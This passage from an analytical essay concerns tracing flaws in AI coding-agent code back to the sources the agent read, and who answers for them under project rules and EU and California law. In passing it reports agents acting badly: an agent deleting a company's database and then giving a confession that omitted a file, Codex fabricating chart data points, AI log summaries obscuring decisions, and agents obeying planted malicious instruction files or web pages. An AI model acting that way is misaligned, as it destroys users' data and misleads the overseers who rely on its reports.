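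Blaming just one of the two authors would be arbitrary. As with pyflow's outdated test path, more of the responsibility probably belongs to whoever made the change without updating the text. The test also affects the repair, because if a team corrects only the page, the next agent will probably make the same mistake.

### What coding agents open and what they use

Few researchers have run removal tests on coding agents. Researchers more often compare the code an agent opened with the code it needed. *ContextBench* has 1,136 tasks from 66 projects. For each task, experts worked backward from a correct fix and marked the code that a programmer would need to see. To check their selections, they gave a model only that code and ran the project's tests on the fixes it wrote.

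The models in the study retrieved a lot of code that the experts had not marked. On a subset of 500 tasks, GPT-5 looked at about 700 lines per task, in six steps on average. Only 30% of the lines it retrieved were marked, though it found 61% of all the marked lines. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more selective, and 53% of the lines it retrieved were marked, but it found only 31% of all the marked lines. So for these 2025 models, a log of what the agent opened would be a poor guide to which code mattered.

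Just before submitting its fix, each agent also had to list the code it had used. The study compared these lists with the logs to calculate a "usage drop" score for relevant code that the agent had opened but not listed. The score, where lower is better, was 0.18 for GPT-5, 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.44 for Devstral 2. *ContextBench* treats the unlisted code as unused, but the lists are the agents' own accounts, and nobody removed a file to see whether the fix changed. The instructions also limited the lists to source code, so a page like docs/reset-flow.md could not appear. The page would also be missing from the code that experts marked as relevant, because they marked what a correct fix needs, and a flaw may come from something that no correct fix would use.

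*Evaluating AGENTS.md* came closer to a removal test by running four coding agents with and without instruction files. With the files, the agents took more steps, cost more to run, tested more and explored more widely, but their success rate did not change significantly. The study also found that whether agents used the tool uv depended largely on whether the files mentioned it, an effect that a tester measuring only success would miss. A test of reliance has to measure the flaw itself, such as the missing expiry, because the agent may complete the task either way.

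A file can also influence the code by leading the agent to other files. Qin and Xie (2026), in *Agent Retrieval Bench*, ran a pilot with 45 samples in which they varied the files an agent started with. Agents that started with files from a search then found the right files more accurately, and with less exploring, than agents that started with random irrelevant ones. The pilot had only one run per sample, so the evidence is thin. If the effect is real, a tester who deletes a file from the final context will miss part of its influence, because the context still contains the other files it led the agent to open.

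### The right action with the wrong document

The tests so far have started from a flaw, but an agent can also do the right thing and credit the wrong document. For *Correct Is Not Governed*, Salas (2026) wrote five business scenarios and 13 company records, including drafts, expired waivers and research notes that the agent was supposed to reject. Phi-4, a small open model, then went through each scenario three times, each time choosing an action and citing records to justify it.

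With plain retrieval, where the model searches the records and answers from what it finds, it chose the right action in all 15 runs but cited records that did not apply in six. Salas introduces the problem with an agent that relies on a draft or an expired waiver, but none of the six errors involved either. For a harmless change to an internal theme, the model cited an exception for internal tools and a public brand standard. For an unresolved proposal involving biometric data, it cited a research note. It made the same mistake in all three runs of each scenario, so the six errors amount to two distinct mistakes. No record governed the decision in either scenario, and the model seems to have cited the closest ones it could find.

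Salas then added a separate step that checked which records applied before the model made its final choice. When the model called that step only for consequential decisions, all six errors disappeared, but the runs took 21 model calls instead of 15. When the step ran for every scenario, it accepted an irrelevant exception in two of the 15 runs.

The experiment measured citations, so it can't show that a wrong record influenced any action. Deleting the research note and running the scenario again would have tested that. A wrong record could still influence code without anyone noticing. If the password-reset agent had set a one-hour expiry because it read an abandoned draft that happened to match the current rule, the code would be correct and nobody would investigate. The draft would still be there to mislead an agent after the team changed the rule again.

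In another of Salas's experiments, a privacy rule changed partway through a process with six tasks. A system that had stored which tasks depended on which rule repeated one task per run, while a system without that information repeated all six. Finding the tasks to repeat is like finding every commit from a session that read an outdated page, except that Salas declared the dependencies in advance and a coding agent's dependencies are usually unknown.

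Salas also reports that an automatic check meant to block cases with missing documents failed on a new set, where it stopped all 23 incomplete cases but also all seven complete ones. A company that wants its agents to act only on approved documents should try the rule on its own files before letting it block any work.

### What a rerun can't recover

A removal test depends on how complete the tester's copy of the context is. A tester who has the exact request that the harness sent can replay the single step that produced the flaw, but one who has only a list of files and hashes has to run the whole session again. Models choose their words partly at random, so in the new session the agent may search for a different term and never open the outdated page. The tester then has to compare many sessions that include the page with many that don't.

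Tang and colleagues show that a rerun can drift far from the original when the model also changes. They had two small open models regenerate the agent's messages in existing conversations, then kept only the statements whose whole chain of sources survived. In the set made with GPT-4.1, 398 of about 3,100 statements (13%) remained for one model and 319 (10%) for the other. In a set of shorter conversations, 59% and 49% remained. Rerunning the original model should give better results, but the vendor may have retired it by the time anyone finds the flaw. The harness may also have changed, as Claude Code's default settings did in the spring of 2026.

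An investigator in that position can still use an open model to trace the old transcript, as Tang and colleagues did with the GPT-4.1 conversations. The trace can show where a piece of information entered the session. But the attention weights come from the open model, so the result is only indirect evidence of what influenced GPT-4.1.

Hidden reasoning causes a similar problem. Using a small open model with visible reasoning, Cohen-Wang and colleagues showed that AT2 can score the sentences of a model's reasoning as sources. A customer whose local transcript lacks the reasoning can't do this. If the outdated page shaped the reasoning and the reasoning shaped the code, the customer's test could give a badly wrong estimate of the page's influence. Often only the vendor can run the test properly, and the vendor may itself be under suspicion.

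Asking the agent which sources it used takes much less work than running a test, but its answer is a weak substitute. The PocketOS agent's confession omitted the file that contained the token, and Salas's model cited records that did not apply. Compaction can make an agent's citations even less reliable. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) checked citations against both the shortened text that a model had received and the original sources. In 16 comparisons, citation precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.13 to 0.74 higher against the shortened text. An agent that cites docs/reset-flow.md after compaction may be describing the summary accurately even if the page itself doesn't support the claim.

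## Who answers for the code: project rules and the law

A removal test can show that an outdated page led to a flaw, but it can't settle who has to repair the flaw or pay for the damage. Some software projects have their own rules about that, and legislation also affects it.

Some of the strictest project rules come from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research center. Its program TMAP8 simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through the materials of a fusion power plant. It follows NQA-1, a nuclear industry quality standard with around 150 software requirements. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) describe their rules for code produced with agents and their first two attempts to work under them.

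Under these rules, the person directing the work is the author, no matter how much of the code the agent wrote. NQA-1 requires someone other than the originator to verify the work. If the project treated the agent as the originator, the developer who prompted it could check the result and count as independent. Naming the developer as the author prevents this. The verifier must also be human, because an AI review alone is not enough.

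Each contribution must link to an issue, which is the project's written account of a change and the reason for it. Developers must state in their commits how they used AI, and the session log goes into the repository with the code.

### What went wrong at the laboratory

In the first trial, Claude Code read a published paper on a tritium release experiment and turned its model into code. The paper was ambiguous about a term for the tritium that escapes as heat repairs defects in the material. The agent copied the omission and left the term out, so the simulation overestimated how much tritium stayed trapped. Automated checks alone did not find the error, but human review and extensive testing did.

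A read record would have listed the paper, but a reviewer who trusted the paper would have learned nothing from that. The reviewer had to know enough physics to notice what was missing. In the second trial, developers asked Codex to extract data points from a chart. It ignored some and made up others without expressing any doubt. The chart was correct, so a record showing that Codex had read the right version of it would have looked reassuring. The team ended up extracting the data by hand.

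The logs also caused trouble. Bhave and colleagues report that AI-written summaries of the sessions "abbreviated or obscured" the agent's decisions. They suggest instructing the agent to preserve important decisions and prompts, but they also found that agents overlooked written instructions during long sessions. Their better suggestion is a Git hook that adds the raw log to every commit, even if the agent overlooks its instructions.

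Raw logs pile up quickly, however. At the 99 KB per session that Richards and colleagues measured for GitHub's cloud agent, 10,000 sessions would take up

10,000 × 99 KB = 990,000 KB,

or about 1 GB. A company archive can absorb that easily, but in a Git repository everyone who copies the full project downloads it. Bhave and colleagues propose keeping recent logs in full and simplifying or compressing older ones. Lossless compression would be harmless, but a simplified log could lack the very step that an investigator needs when a fault turns up two years later. Their evidence is one team's account of its own rules, with no count of how often the summaries went wrong. The omitted term is still a clear example of an agent repeating a mistake it had read.

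### The Linux kernel and GitHub

The Linux kernel project also makes a person responsible, but it keeps much less evidence. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* prohibits agents from adding a Signed-off-by line, with which a contributor certifies the right to submit the code. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code and take "full responsibility" for it. The rules grew out of a 2025 meeting of the kernel's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. They agreed that human accountability was non-negotiable, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

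The Linux kernel project originally asked contributors for an Assisted-by line naming the agent and model version. In July 2026, the developer Christian Brauner proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that the names were free advertising and added little useful information. Corbet (2026), in *coding-assistants*, passed the proposal on and noted that at least one maintainer was already removing the lines. Layton (2026), in *Documentation*, wanted to drop the requirement altogether because contributors followed it unevenly and nobody had a clear purpose for the information. The kernel documentation included the short version in September, but the whole attribution section was gone by early November.

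Layton had a point, because a label that some people omit and others delete is poor evidence. But an investigator who wants to rerun a session needs to know which model it used. Bhave and colleagues saw little value in trying to put models under version control, though they thought it useful to note the model version with each commit.

The kernel also requires an agent to read all the process documentation before it looks for a bug, and not to "rely on isolated parts found by keyword search." Coding agents find much of their material by keyword search, so they could easily break this rule. The contributor doesn't have to submit evidence of whether the agent complied. A read record with line ranges would provide it, and a maintainer could reject a patch if the agent had opened only 40 lines of a long document.

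GitHub sells Agentic Autofix, a feature that writes fixes for security alerts. In a November 2026 interview for Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix*, the interviewer asked Marcelo Oliveira, a GitHub vice president, who is responsible if a fix closes one hole and quietly opens another. Oliveira answered that GitHub is accountable for the quality of the fixes it suggests and that customers decide what to merge. Both parts of his answer apply to the interviewer's example, in which GitHub suggested a bad fix and the customer merged it. He did not explain what GitHub's accountability would involve, such as whether it would pay for any damage.

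He did say that the agent reruns GitHub's security scanners and the project's own tests. Those checks would catch some bad fixes, but they could miss a reset token that never expires if none of them looks for an expiry time. GitHub also chooses the model, and Agentic Autofix writes "memories" for Copilot. If a memory were wrong, a later agent might follow it even though nobody at the customer had written or seen it.

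### Whoever merges the code

The kernel's approach has several advantages. A person who doesn't understand a change can refuse to merge it or ask for a smaller one. Programmers have always worked from manuals that might be out of date, and they still had to fix the code they wrote from them. A named person can also still answer for the code after the transcript has expired and the vendor has retired the model. If a bad source excused developers, they would be better off not knowing what their agents had read.

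On this view, a read record can't shift the duty to anyone else. It still helps the person who has the duty by showing which page to correct and which other commits to check. It may even make the duty heavier, because a reviewer given a short list that included docs/reset-flow.md would struggle to claim they had no reason to open the page.

The opposing view is that blame should follow knowledge and control. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The person shields the system and the companies behind it from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

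A reviewer who approves an agent's code can easily end up in that position. The reviewer in NVIDIA's test could not see the malicious instruction file. If the reviewer is always held responsible, other people also have less reason to prevent the next fault. The vendor decides whether to display file names, the employer decides how many agents each developer supervises, and some team owns the outdated page. Any of them might have been able to prevent the flaw with less effort than the reviewer would have needed to find it.

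A read record is essential on this view, because the share of blame depends on what it contains. In the password-reset example, it could move the blame like this:

| What the session record shows | Where more of the blame would go |
|---|---|
| The agent read the outdated page, and its name never appeared on screen | The team that changed the rule without updating the page, and the vendor for its display |
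| The agent warned the developer that the page might be wrong | The developer |
| The agent found nothing about expiry times | The developer and the reviewer, who should have specified or checked one |
| The agent obeyed a file that a malicious library had planted | The library's author |

If whoever merges the code answers for it, that person is the same in all four rows.

The record could also make the crumple zone worse. A company could attach a list of forty files to every pull request and later argue that it had told the reviewer about all of them. A reviewer with ten minutes would be easier to blame without being better informed. A list that marked the few unusual files, such as an instruction file missing from the project's history, would give the reviewer a real chance of noticing a problem.

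Responsibility depends largely on whether the reviewer could have found the fault in the change itself. Someone reviewing a password-reset endpoint can see in the new code that the expiry time is missing, and should ask about it even if they have never heard of the page. The missing tritium term was much harder to see, because the code looked complete without it. Idaho National Laboratory can reasonably hold people fully responsible because its rules also require a second, independent reviewer, and NQA-1 requires qualified staff. A company that holds its developers fully responsible without requiring an independent reviewer is treating them unfairly.

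It also helps to separate repair from blame. The person who merged the code may have to fix it and explain it to users, even if an internal review finds that another team caused most of the problem.

### European product liability

Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a claimant must prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. The directive explicitly counts software as a product. It covers products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from December 9.

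A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. If a web application's reset tokens never expire, it hardly matters to the customer whether the agent copied that rule from an old page or produced it without a source. The defendant would normally be the company that supplied the application, not the employee who merged the code.

Many victims of bad software can't use the directive:

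| Situation | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A company loses its customer database, as PocketOS did | No, only natural persons can claim |
| An intruder deletes a customer's family photos | Possibly, because the data was not for professional use |
| An intruder reads a customer's private messages but changes nothing | Not for that alone; the person would need a covered injury, such as medically recognized psychological harm |
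| A freelancer loses work files | No, because the data was for professional use |
| A volunteer's free library, supplied outside any business, causes the damage | Not from the volunteer |

Amazon's wiki incident would probably fall outside the directive too, since a lost order is not one of the listed kinds of damage. But the directive leaves data protection law and ordinary contract claims in place, so the customer whose messages an intruder read might still have a claim under the GDPR.

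Suppose an intruder uses an old reset email to get into an account and delete the photos, and the owner sues. Once the owner presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The company can also ask for the owner's evidence, such as proof of who had access to the mailbox.

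A session transcript could be relevant evidence, though a judge might decide that the code is enough. If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The court also presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. Even after full disclosure, the court must presume the defect, the causal link, or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that whatever is presumed is likely.

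The court can also require the company to present its evidence in an understandable form. For an agent's session, that would probably mean a summary. The experience at Idaho National Laboratory is a good reason to check that summary if an AI writes it.

A perfect read record would give the company little protection against the customer's claim. Even if it proved that a malicious library had tampered with the agent's instructions, the company would still owe the full amount, because a third party's act doesn't reduce liability for a defective product. Showing that the reviewer had never heard of the outdated page wouldn't help either. A manufacturer can escape liability if science and technology could not have revealed the defect at the time, but not merely because its own staff didn't know about it.

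The record becomes more useful once the company has paid and wants some of the money back. It could pursue another business liable for the same damage, or sue a supplier under their contract. The maker of the coding agent might argue that it supplied only text. Bare source code is not a product under the new rules, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), and the company that built the code into its application would be the manufacturer.

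The agent is also software, so someone might bring a claim directly against its vendor. If an agent deleted a hobbyist's photos after reading a malicious web page, the hobbyist could argue that a safe agent would not have obeyed the page. The record of what the agent read would matter a great deal in such a case. Vendors update these programs constantly, so courts may also have to decide whether the old law or the new one applies to an agent first released in 2025.

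A directive takes effect through national laws, and some countries are late. The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described Germany's work on its law as well advanced and Spain's as at an early stage. On December 4, five days before the deadline, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) noted that Ireland had not published a draft law. The UK's Law Commission has proposed similar rules for software, but it will not finish its report until late 2027.

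### System logs in Italian courts

The European Commission also proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new version. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that nobody would call an exploding phone charger innovative. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act.

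An Italian decree in force since September 30, 2026 lets a court order the disclosure of system logs in a damages claim over the use of an AI system, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. The claimant must first make a plausible case that includes a link between the AI's output and the damage.

The Italian rules go further than the product liability directive in two ways that would matter to a company like PocketOS. They don't appear to be limited to consumers, and the court can order a third party to hand over evidence. A customer suing an application's maker could therefore ask the court for logs that only the agent's vendor holds. A third party that refuses faces a penalty of €1,500 to €10,000, which a large vendor might prefer to pay. A party to the case that refuses risks more, because the court may treat the other side's claims as admitted or draw its own conclusions.

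### The AI Act's logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. The provider and the organization that uses the system must each keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where they must record which database the system searched. For other high-risk systems, it states the logs' purposes, such as identifying risks, but does not require a list of the documents that the system read.

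An ordinary coding agent is probably not high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers fields such as education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but not software development. An AI system can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, a category that the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed when it amended the Act in July. A system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and not if it is solely for automation or user assistance.

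How a coding agent is used can change whether it counts as high-risk, because classification depends heavily on a system's intended purpose, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). An employer that used a coding agent to rank job applicants could turn it into a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties. If a developer uses an agent to write a separate high-risk system, the logging duty applies to the finished system. The maker of that system would have to document how it was developed, but would not have to log every file the agent opened.

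None of these logging duties applies yet. The July amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For now, a company that records what its coding agents read does so voluntarily or under a contract.

### California's limit on blaming the AI

After PocketOS lost its database, Railway's chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI." The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in effect since January 1, 2026, limits that kind of argument in court. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by claiming that the AI "autonomously caused the harm."

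In its analysis of *AB 316* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection worried that autonomous systems behave in ways nobody can foresee. Courts may then struggle with the usual questions of whether a defendant could have expected the harm and was to blame for it.

Under this law, the injured person still has to prove their case, and a defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. If PocketOS's customers sued the company in California, it could not argue that the agent had acted on its own, but it could argue that Railway should have asked for confirmation before deleting the data. Railway had not developed, modified or used the agent, so the law would not stop it from blaming the agent, though it would still have to defend its own system.

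A read record would be useful evidence on the remaining questions. If it showed that the agent had repeatedly opened files containing keys in earlier sessions, the company would find it hard to argue that the deletion was unforeseeable. If it showed that a vendor's update had begun loading a new source without notice, the vendor might bear more of the fault. The defendant can still describe exactly what the agent did, but cannot use the agent's independence as an excuse.

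### Keeping logs and deleting them

A record can therefore help or hurt the company that keeps it, and the company can't know which in advance. Transcripts contain much more than a list of files, including any warnings the agent gave. If the password-reset agent had said the page looked outdated and the developer had carried on anyway, the transcript would prove that the developer had a warning. Without the transcript, the claimant would have only the faulty code. If the agent had given no warning, the company would need the same transcript to show that.

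An agent's later explanations of its actions are especially risky because a judge or jury could mistake one like the PocketOS confession for an admission by the company. The log of tool calls would be the company's best way to correct that impression.

In the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and later to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. These were chatbot conversations, but transcripts of coding sessions are the same kind of stored text. A similar order may override a vendor's promise to delete data after a set period.

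A company that keeps no logs would have nothing to rebut a presumption against it and no way to show a supplier's share of the fault. Keeping none may still look safer, because the EU's disclosure rule covers only evidence that a defendant has. A company whose transcripts had expired on schedule could argue that it had withheld nothing, though courts have yet to decide how far that argument goes.

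Deleting records after a dispute has begun is much riskier. In US federal courts, a company that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. If it destroys them to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume they were unfavorable to the company. Claude Code deletes local transcripts after 30 days by default, so a company that learns of a serious flaw has to stop the deletion on the relevant laptops quickly.

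The ordinary retention periods are far too short for product claims. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, but generally no later than ten years after the product reached the market. Matheson advises life sciences companies to keep safety evidence "readily retrievable." For coding agents, it would be reasonable to keep the short list of reads and hashes for the full ten years, and complete transcripts for that long only for security-sensitive code. Privacy law may limit even this retention, because the records identify employees.

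A company that relies on a coding agent also depends on the session data its vendor keeps, and it can't use the product liability directive to demand that data for its own losses. Its contract should therefore set how long the vendor keeps the data and how soon the vendor must hand it over after a fault.
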